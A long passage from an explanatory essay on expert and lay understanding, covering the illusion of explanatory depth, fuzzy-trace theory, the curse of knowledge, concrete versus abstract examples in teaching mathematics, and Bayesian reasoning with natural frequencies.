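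Alter and colleagues also claimed more broadly that thinking abstractly in general strengthens the illusion. They tried to put people in an abstract frame of mind by asking why they do things such as getting dressed, or in a concrete one by asking how. This changed the size of the illusion but not people's first ratings, where a confusion between purpose and mechanism should have appeared. Zemla and Corral suggest that the "how" questions may have been the wrong kind. Someone who explains how to drive a car describes a procedure and need not think about the engine.

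Körner and colleagues found no support for the broader claim. They used a questionnaire that offers two descriptions of each everyday action, such as "getting organized" or "writing things down" for making a list. The ratings of people who preferred the more abstract descriptions did not fall more in either of the two studies that included the questionnaire.

They also checked the statistics in Alter and colleagues' paper. When an effect is real, studies of it should produce more very small p-values than p-values just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. The six tests did not show this pattern. Their results looked weaker than we would expect even if each test had only a one-in-three chance of detecting a real effect. Six tests are few, but together with the questionnaire results they give good reason to doubt that a general habit of abstract thinking causes the illusion. The narrower claim, that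 people often judge their understanding of a device by what they know of its purpose, has better support.

### What else could lower the ratings?

Part of the fall in people's ratings of their own understanding may have little to do with what they tried to explain. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining a zipper also lowered people's ratings for unrelated things such as snow. People who copied out an explanation lowered their ratings too, though by less. In one of Wilson's experiments, people explained six devices and re-rated twelve, and their ratings fell further for the six they had not explained than for the six they had. In another, part of the drop lasted for a week. So failing to explain one thing seems to make people more modest about others, including things they may understand better.

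Wilson also discusses regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be closer to the average when measured again. But regression should raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so it can't easily explain why the average falls, or why ratings fall for devices but not for recipes.

A more promising explanation is that people confuse what they know with what others know. In experiments that Wilson describes, people read about made-up phenomena and rated their own understanding higher if they had read that scientists understood the phenomena. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that people may also feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

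Relying on others' knowledge is often reasonable. Keil's *Running on Empty?* argues that people know broad patterns of cause and effect rather than detailed mechanisms, and fill the gaps by finding experts and judging their explanations. A cyclist who can see that the chain is loose and knows who can fix it doesn't need to understand the whole bicycle. This understanding is too abstract when the cyclist has to make the repair, or refuses advice because they believe they already know enough.

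Experts have the illusion too. *Understanding, fast and shallow* cites reports of it in both novices and experts, and Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, suggests that professional scientists may have gaps in their understanding much like those of lay people. The experiments on zippers and pens show that lay understanding can be too abstract, but they did not compare people who repair or design such things with people who only use them, so they can't show how much training reduces the problem.

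### Gist and exact detail

Suppose a forecast gives a 6.1342% chance of rain. According to fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, a person who reads it stores two representations in parallel. The verbatim representation is the exact figure, and the gist is its basic meaning, such as "almost no chance of rain".

Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, explains how the theory applies to decisions. People prefer the least precise representation that still distinguishes their options. The simplest distinction is between some and none of what they want. If every option offers some, they ask which offers more, and they use exact numbers only if they have to.

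Lay people rely on gist too. In Broniatowski's example, someone planning a trip to the beach takes the forecast to mean that it won't rain. A meteorologist who sees signs of a cold front takes it to mean that rain is a real possibility. Both have reduced the forecast to a few words, but the meteorologist drew on more knowledge. The theory also holds that experts, within their own field, rely on gist more than novices do. Broniatowski cites research in which NASA engineers thought of choices about launching cargo missions as either "costly" or "costless".

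In *Physician Decision Making and Cardiac Risk*, Reyna and Lloyd (2006) tested this claim on medical judgments. They described nine hypothetical patients, at three levels of risk, to students and physicians with varying knowledge of heart disease. The more knowledgeable groups were better at telling the levels of risk apart, yet they based their decisions on fewer pieces of information.

The more knowledgeable physicians could judge a patient's risk well, but their probability estimates were still inconsistent. They estimated the chance that a patient would have a heart attack, the chance that the patient had coronary artery disease, and the chance of at least one of the two. If the chance of coronary artery disease is 30%, the chance of at least one must be 30% or more, but the physicians' estimates broke rules of this kind.

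The result fits fuzzy-trace theory, but experts may also have used less information because they knew what to ignore, which many theories of expertise would predict. The patients were hypothetical, so the study doesn't show how the physicians treated real ones.

Broniatowski's report has an invented example in which the expert's knowledge is easier to see. It concerns classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, here for detecting malicious behavior online. One classifier gives the right answer only 26.7% of the time. A novice might think it less useful than one that is right 52.4% of the time. An expert notices that there are only two possible answers, so that whenever the first classifier is wrong, the opposite answer is right. If we swap its labels, its accuracy becomes

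100% − 26.7% = 73.3%

The expert's simple conclusion is that the first classifier has some predictive power and the second is hardly better than tossing a coin. But the expert also has to know that the two categories are equally common in the data. If nine accounts in ten were harmless, a program that called every account harmless would be right 90% of the time, and an accuracy of 73.3% would be unimpressive. With three categories, swapping the labels would no longer work, because knowing that one answer was wrong would still leave two others.

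### Can "gist" explain anything?

The theory may be too easy to fit to the facts, because almost any simple judgment has a bottom line that we could call its gist. In another of Broniatowski's examples, a patient with a throat infection has a 5% to 10% chance of a bacterial illness. A doctor who withholds antibiotics may be acting on the gist that they almost certainly won't help. One who prescribes them may be acting on the gist that "it's better to be safe than sorry". Once we know what the doctor did, we can find a gist to match. Broniatowski also writes that people who are good with numbers may prefer more precise representations, so the theory allows for skilled people using either more detail or less.

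Defenders of the theory reply that it makes predictions that other theories do not. Their best-known evidence comes from a choice between two ways of fighting a disease that threatens 600 people. One saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so both save 200 on average. Most people choose the certain option. But when the same options are described in terms of deaths, as 400 people dying for certain or a one-third chance that nobody dies, most choose the gamble.

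Fuzzy-trace theory proposes that the switch occurs because people think of the outcomes as some or none. In the first version, they prefer saving some lives to perhaps saving none. In the second, they prefer a chance of no deaths to some deaths.

Reyna and Brainerd tested this by removing the chance of saving nobody from the gamble's description. If people read only that there is a one-third chance of saving 600, the simplest gist of both options is that some people are saved, so the theory predicts that the preference for the certain option will weaken or disappear. Prospect theory, the main rival, gives saving nobody a value of zero, so leaving it out should make no difference. In the experiments, the effect of the wording largely disappeared.

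David Mandel, another psychologist, has objected that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two versions describe different choices. That would weaken the evidence for fuzzy-trace theory, but the theory would still be testable, because researchers could state its prediction before they ran the experiment. The theory is harder to test on doctors' decisions, because researchers would have to find out which gist a doctor has in mind before they see what the doctor prescribes.

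Reliance on gist can also make experts less consistent. Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2014), in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, gave 30 problems of this type to US intelligence agents, college students and other adults. The wording changed the agents' choices more than the students', although the agents were more confident. This agrees with the theory's claim that people rely more on gist as they gain experience. But agents and students differ in many ways besides experience, and the problems required no knowledge of intelligence work.

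### Why the sorting results still hold

Chi and colleagues found that novices sorted physics problems by the objects in them, while experts sorted them by physical laws. The laws are abstract in two senses: they are hidden rather than visible, and they are general rules rather than particular cases. In the illusion of explanatory depth and fuzzy-trace theory, "abstract" has a third sense, a goal or bottom line rather than a step-by-step mechanism. Someone's understanding can be concrete in one sense and abstract in another, as Bill's was of his thermostat.

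An expert who labels a problem "conservation of energy" uses a gist much as the expert with the classifiers does. The label is short and leaves out the ramp, the spring and most of the numbers. It is also more abstract than the label "springs" in the senses that Chi and colleagues studied, because it names a general law about quantities that nobody can see.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tried to combine the two lines of research. They expected people to explain devices badly because, like Chi's novices, they recall surface features and not causal relations. To draw attention to the relations, they asked some students to list things similar to a zipper and say how they were alike and different. The students suggested buttons, Velcro and staples, which all hold things together, but seldom said how any of them does it. After they explained the zipper, their ratings fell further than those of students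 who had only described what a zipper looks like.

These students focused on a zipper's purpose rather than its appearance, but they still did not know how it works. A short statement of purpose is therefore weak evidence of how well someone understands a system. A lay person and an aquarium expert might both say that a filter keeps the water clean, but the expert could also explain why scrubbing it spotless might kill the fish.

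## What happens when experts explain things to lay people?

An aquarium expert may know why scrubbing a filter clean can kill the fish and still fail to explain this to someone who has just bought a tank. The expert has to decide what to say and judge how much the listener already knows. In experiments, experts gave more abstract instructions than beginners did, and people with more knowledge were worse at judging what others would find hard. Abstract explanations sometimes help people later with a task nobody explained, so it is less clear that they are worse.

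### Instructions for wiring a circuit

Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001), in *Bothered by abstraction*, compared how experts and beginners taught novices to wire an electronic circuit. The experts used more abstract and advanced statements than the beginners, and fewer concrete ones. To take an invented example, a beginner might say "clip the red wire to the second post", while an expert might say "complete the circuit so that current reaches the lamp". The expert's instruction applies to many circuits, but a novice who doesn't know what completes a circuit can't follow it.

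In a second study, novices followed instructions from either an expert or a beginner. Those taught by beginners did better at the task and reported fewer problems with the instructions. But on a different task in the same domain, the novices taught by experts did better. Hinds and colleagues concluded that the experts' abstract concepts had helped novices apply what they had learned to something new.

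In *Expertise*, zenlex (2022), a software blogger who read the whole paper, adds that the instructions were videos and that half of the novices repeated the original task instead of switching to a new one. In this group too, novices taught by experts improved more than those taught by beginners. They had more room to improve because they had done worse the first time, but the result suggests that the advantage of learning from a beginner shrinks with practice.

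The experts and beginners probably differed in more than how abstractly they spoke. An expert might also go faster, skip steps or order them better. To find out whether the abstract statements caused the later advantage, researchers would have to give some novices the experts' instructions with those statements removed.

Explanations might help by giving the reasons behind an expert's actions. *Modeling Expertise*, from the National Academies Press, uses the example of a trainee watching an expert deal with a fault when a light is flashing, a dial reads "off" and an alarm is sounding. The expert checks the power supply, swaps a circuit board and resets a gauge. The trainee might learn a separate rule for each sign, such as checking the power supply whenever the light flashes. But the expert may have recognized the three signs together as one kind of fault, and might do something completely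 different if the light and the dial came with another sign in place of the alarm. The trainee could fix the same fault again by copying the steps, but to fix a different fault, they would need to know why the expert took those steps.

Experts can't always give the reason. The same chapter describes how Schoenfeld taught mathematics by solving problems aloud. He tried a simpler case, hoping to find a pattern, but dropped it after looking at the result, saying "I don't really see anything that I can push". His students could learn to try simple cases, but he hadn't told them how he knew this one wouldn't help.

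### What experts expect beginners to find hard

In 1999 Pamela Hinds studied how well people could predict the time a beginner would need for simple tasks on a cell phone, such as saving a voicemail message. According to OpenSesame, a company that offers online courses, the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time. Experts' predictions didn't improve when Hinds asked them to think back to when they were learning, or when she gave them a list of problems that beginners commonly have. The experts misjudged how hard the steps were to learn. They hadn't forgotten any steps, since they divided the task into as many as beginners did.

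More generally, people who know something tend to overestimate how many others know it, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) examined how people's estimates change as they learn. In the first experiment, 131 students went through the same 40 trivia questions three times. After answering each question, they saw the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without having studied it. Tullis and Feder compared these estimates with the scores of 100 other students, who had answered 44% of the questions correctly on average.

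Such estimates can be too high or too low overall, and they can fail to distinguish easy questions from hard ones. Suppose that 80%, 50% and 20% of students know the answers to three questions. Someone who guesses 90%, 60% and 30% is ten points too high each time but ranks the questions correctly, while someone who guesses 50% for all three gets the average right but misses the differences in difficulty. By the third round, the students' estimates were worse in both ways. The changes were small, and trivia questions are much simpler than a working system. Still, anyone writing an explanation needs to know which parts will give readers trouble, and the students became worse at judging difficulty as they learned.

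Tullis and Feder found that students who had learned the answers had trouble judging which questions others would find hard because they had lost a useful clue, not simply because they couldn't set aside what they knew. At first, a question that they struggled with was likely to be hard for others too. Once they had learned the answers, their own performance was a poor guide to which questions were hard. They relied on it less as they learned, but they had nothing better to go on. In a later experiment, getting people to rely less on their own knowledge did not make their estimates more accurate.

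This helps explain why several obvious remedies have failed. Tullis and Feder cite studies in which people did no better when researchers warned them about the bias, told them to concentrate on the other person's perspective, or rewarded them for ignoring what they knew. None of these remedies gives an expert new information about the listener. Hinds's list of common problems did give some information of this kind, but it didn't help either, so general facts about beginners may not be enough.

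Information about a particular listener might be more useful, but experts don't always collect it when they can. *Modeling Expertise* cites research by Putnam in which expert tutors often didn't work out what their student understood or fit their feedback to the student's level. OpenSesame recommends testing a course on real students to see how long they take, which avoids having to guess what beginners will find hard.

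### Measuring cups or meaningless symbols?

If abstract statements help novices with new tasks, perhaps teachers should use fewer concrete examples. An experiment that Jennifer Kaminski, Vladimir Sloutsky and Andrew Heckler published in *Science* in 2008 seemed to support this. They taught undergraduates what mathematicians call a group of order 3, a system of three elements in which combining any two gives one of the three. It works like adding the numbers 0, 1 and 2 and subtracting 3 whenever the total is 3 or more, so 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1.

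Twenty of the students learned the system from pictures of measuring cups that were one-third full, two-thirds full or full. They had to work out how much liquid was left over after combining cups. For example, two cups that are each two-thirds full fill one container, with a third of a cup left over. Another 18 students learned the same system as a set of symbols left by an ancient civilization, in which a flag, a square and a circle combined according to fixed rules.

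Everyone then took a test on a children's game involving objects such as a ladybug and a vase. The researchers told the students that the game followed the rules they had just learned and gave a few examples, but did not teach the game. Both groups had learned the original system about equally well, scoring 80% with symbols and 76% with cups. On the new game, the students who had learned from symbols scored 76%, and those who had learned from cups scored 44%.

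People who learned from the symbols also did better than those who learned from three concrete examples together, or from the cups followed by the symbols. Newspapers reported the study widely, and a *New York Times* science column advised teachers to "let the apples, oranges and locomotives stay in the real world".

Jones (2009), in *Transfer, Abstraction, and Context*, objected that the cups and the symbols differed mathematically. Liquids are quantities that add up to a whole with some left over, but the flags and circles used as symbols are not, and neither are the ladybugs and vases in the new game. So the game may have been easier for the students who had learned from symbols because it was more like their lesson.

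Jones also pointed out that the researchers had told the students to use what they had just learned. Kaminski, Sloutsky and Heckler (2009), in *Concrete Instantiations of Mathematics*, stressed that the students who learned from cups failed in spite of this help, which does make their failure more striking. But outside an experiment people usually have to notice for themselves that an old idea applies, and the other group's success is weak evidence that those students would have noticed without being told.

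De Bock, Deprez and colleagues (2011), in *Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics*, repeated the experiment with Belgian undergraduates and added a concrete test about slices of pizza. The table gives the average test scores, with the number of students in brackets.

| | Tested on the children's game | Tested on pizza slices |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from symbols | 75% (23) | 73% (30) |
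| Learned from cups | 50% (28) | 84% (24) |

Students who had learned from symbols again did better on the original test, but those who had learned from cups did better on the concrete test. Similarity between the lesson and the test explains much of this pattern, but not all. Students who had learned from symbols did about equally well on both tests, so with these materials symbols were the safer choice for a teacher who didn't know which kind of problem students would face later.

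Trninic, Kapur and Sinha say in *The Disappearing "Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math"* that the cups were flawed because the full cup stood for zero, which led to some strange sums. They used an empty cup for zero instead.

| Rule | What the original cups leave over | What the redesigned cups leave over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 = 0 | Full and full leave full | Empty and empty leave empty |
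| 1 + 2 = 0 | ⅓ and ⅔ leave full | ⅓ and ⅔ leave empty |
| 2 + 2 = 1 | ⅔ and ⅔ leave ⅓ | ⅔ and ⅔ leave ⅓ |

In the original version, a third and two thirds make a full cup, as they do in ordinary addition. This hides the system's most important feature, that the count goes back to zero. Trninic and colleagues also made the stories more alike. In the original materials, students given the symbols imagined they were archaeologists, while one of the concrete examples involved a cook who burned part of every pizza. In the new version, every lesson and every test with a story was about a children's game from another country.

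Each group had 38 Swiss students. Those who learned from the redesigned cups scored 95% on the lesson itself, while those who learned from symbols scored 70%. On the test with the ladybug and the vase, the cups group scored 73% and the symbols group 78%, a gap too small to be reliable. The cups group did slightly better on a concrete test about tennis balls, scoring 95% compared with 90%.

Trninic and colleagues also included a formal test with five numbers instead of three, in which 4 + 2 = 1. The students who had learned from cups scored 78% and the others 70%, but this difference was not reliable when the analysis included everyone. Both groups took this test after working through the other two, so it is weaker evidence of the lessons' effects than the earlier tests are.

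Another difference is that the two earlier studies excluded students who scored below chance on the lesson, while Trninic and colleagues kept everyone. In their data, only students who had learned from symbols scored that low. Excluding such students therefore makes symbols look better than they are, although it would not have changed the results of this experiment.

Trninic and colleagues changed both the cup and the stories, so they can't tell which change mattered. But if such small changes can remove the advantage of symbols, the 2008 result probably depended on those particular cups. It does not support a general rule that concrete examples keep people from applying an idea elsewhere.

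The experiments also provide little evidence about why experts' instructions helped novices wire a different circuit. The symbols were abstract only because they had no familiar meaning. Students in both groups learned the same general rules, such as that the order in which they combined two things made no difference. In the circuit study, by contrast, the experts' instructions seem to have included general ideas that the beginners' instructions left out.

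### Starting with the cups and ending with the symbols

Teachers can use both concrete examples and symbols by starting with a concrete case and removing the details in steps, a method researchers call concreteness fading. The psychologist Jerome Bruner recommended this in 1966. To teach the number three, for example, a teacher might show three apples, then a picture of three apples, three dots, three tally marks, and finally the numeral 3.

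Goldstone and Sakamoto (2003), in *The Transfer of Abstract Principles Governing Complex Adaptive Systems*, studied how students learned from a simulation of ants looking for food. Students understood the simulation better when it showed realistic ants and fruit than when it showed dots and patches. But among students who did poorly on it, those who had seen the dots and patches were better at applying its principle to a new simulation.

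In *The transfer of scientific principles using concrete and idealized simulations*, Goldstone and Son (2005) switched some students between realistic and plain pictures halfway through. Students who saw realistic ants and then plain dots did better on a new simulation than students who saw the dots first or saw only one kind of picture. However, even the dots were labeled as ants, so the lesson never became very abstract.

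McNeil and Fyfe (2012), in *"Concreteness fading" promotes transfer of mathematical knowledge*, tested a longer sequence with the materials from the 2008 experiment. They divided 73 undergraduates at a selective American university into three groups:

- The concrete group learned the system from measuring cups, then pizza slices, then tennis balls.
- The symbol group learned it only from meaningless symbols.
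- The fading group began with the cups. The researchers then told them that the Roman numerals I, II and III would stand for the cups, and finally that any symbols would do.

Everyone answered 24 practice questions in total, then took a 24-question test on a new game immediately, one week later and three weeks later. The fading group averaged 22.9 correct answers over the three tests, compared with 20.0 for the other two groups combined. After three weeks, 14 of 20 students in the fading group had a perfect score, compared with 17 of 45 in the other groups.

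The symbol group's early advantage over the concrete group also shrank. On the first test, the symbol group averaged 21.0 and the concrete group 16.7. Three weeks later the averages were 21.0 and 19.8, which were not reliably different. McNeil and Fyfe suggest that sleep and time may turn concrete memories into more general knowledge. But they tested everyone three times, and they add that this repeated testing could also have helped the concrete group catch up, so they can't separate the two explanations.

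The study provides stronger evidence that fading works better than concrete examples alone than that it works better than symbols alone. In their main analysis, McNeil and Fyfe compared the fading group with the other two groups combined, and the concrete group's poor scores accounted for most of the difference on the first test. The symbol group averaged about 21 out of 24 on every test, less than two points behind the fading group. The fading group was also the only one that saw three very different kinds of picture, and this variety could have helped even without the gradual order.

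Kaminski's team had also tried cups followed by symbols in 2008, but students who saw only the symbols did better. The students who saw both were told that the two systems had the same rules, but not which symbol matched which cup. If the fading sequence works better, it may be because it makes these connections explicit.

Other research favors presenting concrete and abstract versions together. *Teaching with concrete and abstract visual representations* (2011) reports three experiments. In two of them, students who learned with abstract diagrams did better on new problems than students who learned with concrete ones. In one, they also did better than students who went from concrete diagrams to abstract ones. But students who had both kinds side by side had an advantage, which the researchers attributed to each kind supporting the other.

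Micallef and Newton (2022), in *The Use of Concrete Examples Enhances the Learning of Abstract Concepts*, had people study definitions of psychological concepts with or without concrete examples, and those who saw examples learned the concepts better. The examples supplemented the abstract definitions, as they do in most explanations, whereas Kaminski's main comparison was between concrete material and abstract material.

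### The task at hand and the next task

The circuit experiment suggests that concrete instructions help people do the current task, while abstract ones help them with the next task. Some other results fit this pattern. Students understood the ant simulation better with realistic pictures, but weaker students transferred the principle better from plain pictures.

But the trade-off does not always appear. In the original experiment with the cups, students learned the system equally well from either version. With the redesigned cups, students learned the system much better and did about as well on the new game. Whether a concrete example limits people seems to depend on how well its details match the idea, how similar the next task is, and how able the learners are. Most participants in these experiments were university students, and those who combined cups and symbols learned an artificial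 system in a single session.

Step-by-step instructions therefore make the most sense when people only need to do one thing, such as saving a voicemail message. Someone who looks after an aquarium will eventually face a problem that the instructions don't cover. Following the instruction "Never scrub the filter spotless" protects the bacteria in the filter, but the owner wouldn't learn from it that a chemical added to the water might kill them too. If an expert explains that these bacteria remove ammonia, the owner has a way to work that out. The expert can still include the instruction about scrubbing.

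## Why are probabilities and averages hard to convey?

Knowing that bacteria remove ammonia helps an aquarium owner because they do so in every tank. A statistic describes a collection of cases, so she may learn much less from it about her own tank. If 20 of every 100 new tanks lose a fish in the first month, she still doesn't know whether hers will. Averages have the same limitation, since the households in a country can average 2.5 people even though no household has 2.5 people.

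Explaining a statistic therefore requires helping people think about the collection and then about what the statistic means for the one case they care about, and both steps are difficult.

### Maria, the coins and the spinner

The law of large numbers says that the average of a large random sample tends to be closer to the long-run average than the average of a small sample. With a fair coin, the share of heads typically differs from 50% by about 16 percentage points in 10 tosses, but by only about 1.6 points in 1,000. Someone who wants an unusual result, such as 60% to 80% heads, should therefore toss the coin only a few times. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 equally likely ways. Six heads occur in 210 of them, seven in 120 and eight in 45, so the chance is

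(210 + 120 + 45) / 1,024 ≈ 0.37

In 1,000 tosses, the chance of 60% to 80% heads is less than one in a billion.

Joseph Wagner (2006) used questions like this in a series of interviews with Maria, a first-year college student taking her first statistics course. As diSessa retells the case, Maria learned with some difficulty to answer the questions about coins. The interviewer then showed her a spinner with ten equal segments, seven blue and three green, and asked whether she would want more spins or fewer to get blue between 40% and 60% of the time. The answer is again fewer, because the chance is about 0.34 in 10 spins and less than one in a billion in 1,000. Maria said that the spinner was "not like the coins" and that the number of spins made no difference, since the arrow would probably land on blue however often she spun it.

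Maria understood the chances for a single spin, but she did not see that the share of blue over many spins would be predictable. When the interviewer offered to simulate many sets of spins on a computer, she only hesitantly suggested that the results would cluster around 70%. She was surprised when they did, and her reasoning about the spinner improved. diSessa isn't sure why the coin had seemed different to her. Maria may have thought of the even chance as part of the coin itself, or may have found one half easier to think about than seven tenths.

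A later question concerned men registering for the military draft at post offices. If American men average 5 feet 9 inches, is a small or a large post office more likely to record an average height above 6 feet on a given day? Suppose the standard deviation of men's heights, a measure of their typical distance from the average, is 3 inches. The average height of *n* men then has a standard deviation of 3/√n inches, which is 1.5 inches for 4 men and 0.3 inches for 100. An office that registers 4 men a day would record an average above 6 feet about one day in 44, and an office that registers 100 practically never would.

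At first Maria had no idea how to answer the post office problem. The interviewer then asked whether she would use a large or a small sample of men at a university to find their average height. She quickly chose the large one, calling it "more representative" and "more accurate", and used the same idea to solve the problem. diSessa suggests that the mention of sampling reminded her of something she already knew. Her main difficulty was recognizing when the law applied. That ability is one requirement of a coordination class, diSessa's model of an expert concept.

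The two questions about height also differ in form. The university question is about which sample gives a more accurate average, while the post office question is about how often the averages of many samples will be extreme. Experiments on whether people take sample size into account have given contradictory results, but much of the contradiction disappears when we separate these two kinds of question. People find the first kind easier. Maria may therefore have struggled with the post office question partly because of its form, and not only because its setting was unfamiliar.

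### Are people's intuitions about chance wrong?

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people often judge probability by resemblance, a habit they called representativeness. For example, four tosses of a fair coin have a 1 in 16 chance of giving heads, heads, tails, tails and the same chance of giving four heads, but most people think the mixed sequence is more likely because it looks more like what a fair coin would produce. Kahneman and Tversky's view contrasts with that of Jacob Bernoulli, who first formulated the law of large numbers and wrote that "even the stupidest man" knows it by instinct.

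According to diSessa, Kahneman and Tversky thought that learners have to set such intuitions aside and follow formal rules. He argues that Maria's intuition about representative samples led her to the right answer once something had brought it to mind. People's intuition about the coins is also partly right. If the order doesn't matter, two heads and two tails are more likely than four heads, because six of the 16 possible sequences of four flips contain two of each and only one contains four heads.

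Maria correctly expected a large sample to resemble the population. Kahneman and Tversky criticized a slightly different idea, held by people who misjudge the coins, that even four tosses should look typical. diSessa also describes Maria as a fairly extreme case, and the interviewer had to improvise the question that helped her. Her interviews show that an intuition can help someone learn statistics, but not how often it does.

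Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) argued in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* that people have an intuitive version of the law of large numbers that is not tied to any subject, and that teachers can therefore improve it by teaching the rule itself. This conclusion fits less well with diSessa's view. In two of their experiments, brief lessons on the law's formal properties led people to reason statistically more often, and better, about everyday problems. Other researchers later taught the law to 276 university, secondary and middle school students in ordinary classes, and the benefits extended to new topics.

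These results show that a general lesson can improve a group's reasoning on many topics. But many members of the group may still fail to apply the law in particular situations, as Maria did.

### Eight women out of 103

Maria knew the chance for one spin but had trouble thinking about many spins. A patient with a test result has the opposite problem, because the figures describe many people and she wants to know about herself. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) uses an example about breast cancer screening. Of 40-year-old women who have routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

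Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

The calculation is easier if we imagine 1,000 women:

1. Ten of them have cancer, and 8 of these test positive.
2. The other 990 do not have cancer, but about 95 of these also test positive.
3. So 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer, which is 7.8%.

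Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite a 1982 report that 95 of 100 physicians estimated a 70% to 80% probability that a woman with a positive test has cancer. Their estimate is close to the share of women with cancer who test positive, which is not what they were asked. A patient who remembers only the gist, that most positive screening results are false alarms, would be closer to the truth than those physicians.

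Counts like these, called natural frequencies, help because they all refer to the same 1,000 women, so "8 out of 10" already reflects how rare the disease is. The statement "800 of every 1,000 women with cancer test positive" also uses counts, but it leaves out how rare the disease is, so readers have to account for that with a further calculation. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage therefore predicted that counts like the 800 in 1,000 would be no easier to use than percentages.

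One study tested natural frequencies on 60 students at the University of Salzburg who didn't know Bayes' theorem. The students worked on 15 problems, each in two versions a week apart, and wrote down their reasoning. An answer counted as correct only if both the figure and the method were right. Students answered 16% correctly with ordinary probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies. Shorter versions of the problems gave the combined figures directly, such as how many women both had cancer and tested positive. With these, students answered 28% correctly with probabilities and 50% with natural frequencies.

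The students often made the same mistake as the physicians, giving the test's detection rate as the answer. On the ordinary probability problems, they did this 67 times and reasoned correctly 69 times.

The students also answered a question about one woman in the probability version, while in the natural frequency version they estimated how many women in a new group with positive tests would have cancer, so they never had to apply the result to one person. This difference may not explain much of the improvement. Later studies found little difference when people were given natural frequencies but asked for a probability, but few studies have tested this.

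### Why do most people still fail?

In 2017 McDowell and Jacobs combined the results of 35 papers, with 9,611 participants. They estimated that 4% of people solve a basic problem of this kind when it uses probabilities and 24% when it uses natural frequencies, so most people still get it wrong. With natural frequencies, the success rate ranged from almost zero to 90% across studies.

One reason is that people don't always use the counts they are given. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) gave two problems each to 180 German university students, most of whom were training to teach mathematics. In one problem, 10 of 100,000 people are addicted to heroin. All 10 have fresh needle marks, but so do 190 of the others, so 10 of the 200 people with needle marks, or 5%, are addicted.

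When a problem used natural frequencies, 49% of the students converted them to probabilities before calculating. The table shows the share of correct answers to the two problems combined, by the format the students were given and the format they used.

| Format of the problem | Calculated with natural frequencies | Calculated with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | 61% correct | 9% correct |
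| Probabilities | 53% correct | 13% correct |

Weber and colleagues think that years of schoolwork with probabilities had made the students overlook the easier method of using counts. But the students chose how to calculate, so those who used counts may also have understood the problem better to begin with. The 42 students preparing to teach in academic secondary schools gave far more correct answers than the rest (50% compared with 21%) but used counts about as often, which suggests that better understanding didn't make students more likely to use counts.

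Some people have trouble even with simple sums. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* points out that natural frequencies usually leave only one addition to do, such as 8 + 95, and cites evidence that success drops sharply when a problem needs more than one operation. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found that among 342 college students, natural frequencies helped mainly those who were already good with numbers, so the format may do least for people who need help with them.

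Diagrams can make up for some of this difficulty. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reports from the 2017 analysis that adding a diagram raised the estimated success rate from 24% to 47% with natural frequencies, and from 4% to 26% with probabilities. Probabilities with a diagram worked about as well as natural frequencies without one. The paper also describes an experiment in which most fourth-grade children found the exact answer when they saw natural frequencies as rows of small pictures, one for each person.

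Training can help more than a change of format alone. According to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, only 21% of 160 gynecologists could work out from the probabilities what a positive mammogram meant. After they learned to translate probabilities into natural frequencies, 87% could. Fenwick and colleagues describe another study, in which medical students took a one-hour class. Two months later, 47% of those taught to use natural frequencies solved a problem correctly, compared with 16% of those taught the formula.

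A recent trial with 515 law and medical students compared four computer courses to no training. One course taught natural frequencies alone, two added diagrams to them, and the fourth used a tree diagram of probabilities. Students improved with all four courses, but those who were better at mathematics beforehand gained more. One of the diagrams, which divided people by illness and then by test result, and also in the reverse order, helped students of all abilities.

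### Does it help to count, or to see the groups?

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage think natural frequencies help people reason about risk because human minds evolved to work with counts built up from experience, which is how people learned about risk before percentages existed. They imagine a physician in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people, 10 of whom had a disease. Eight of those 10 had a symptom, and so did 95 of the others. To estimate how likely a new patient with the symptom is to have the disease, the physician needs to remember only the 8 and the 95.

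Other psychologists think that natural frequencies help because they show how one group is part of another: the 8 are among the 10, and the 10 are among the 1,000. If this is right, anything that makes this relationship clear should help, with or without counts. *Analyzing and supporting mental representations and strategies in solving Bayesian problems*, a 2026 paper, suggests that people need something like a spatial picture of the groups, and that a diagram is useful only if it matches that picture.

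Fenwick and colleagues review several findings that support this second view. In one experiment, students learned from diagrams whose numbers were worded as either chances or frequencies. Both groups did well, with 64% to 74% of answers correct after training, and the evidence favored no difference between them. In other experiments, more realistic pictures of people did not help, although they should have made the cases feel more like things to count. Diagrams helped when they clarified a relation between groups that the text had obscured.

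It may also help to think about many people instead of one. A few studies compared natural frequencies with statements such as "8 chances out of 1,000", which divide up the numbers in the same way but refer to one person. McDowell and Jacobs estimated that 40% of people succeeded with the frequencies and 19% with the chance statements.

The two explanations are hard to test separately because counting cases as they occur produces groups inside groups. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage have replied to their critics that their theory included this structure from the start. The two sides still disagree about whether evolution gave people a special ability to use counts, but both give the same advice for explaining a test result, which is to start with one group of people and divide it up.

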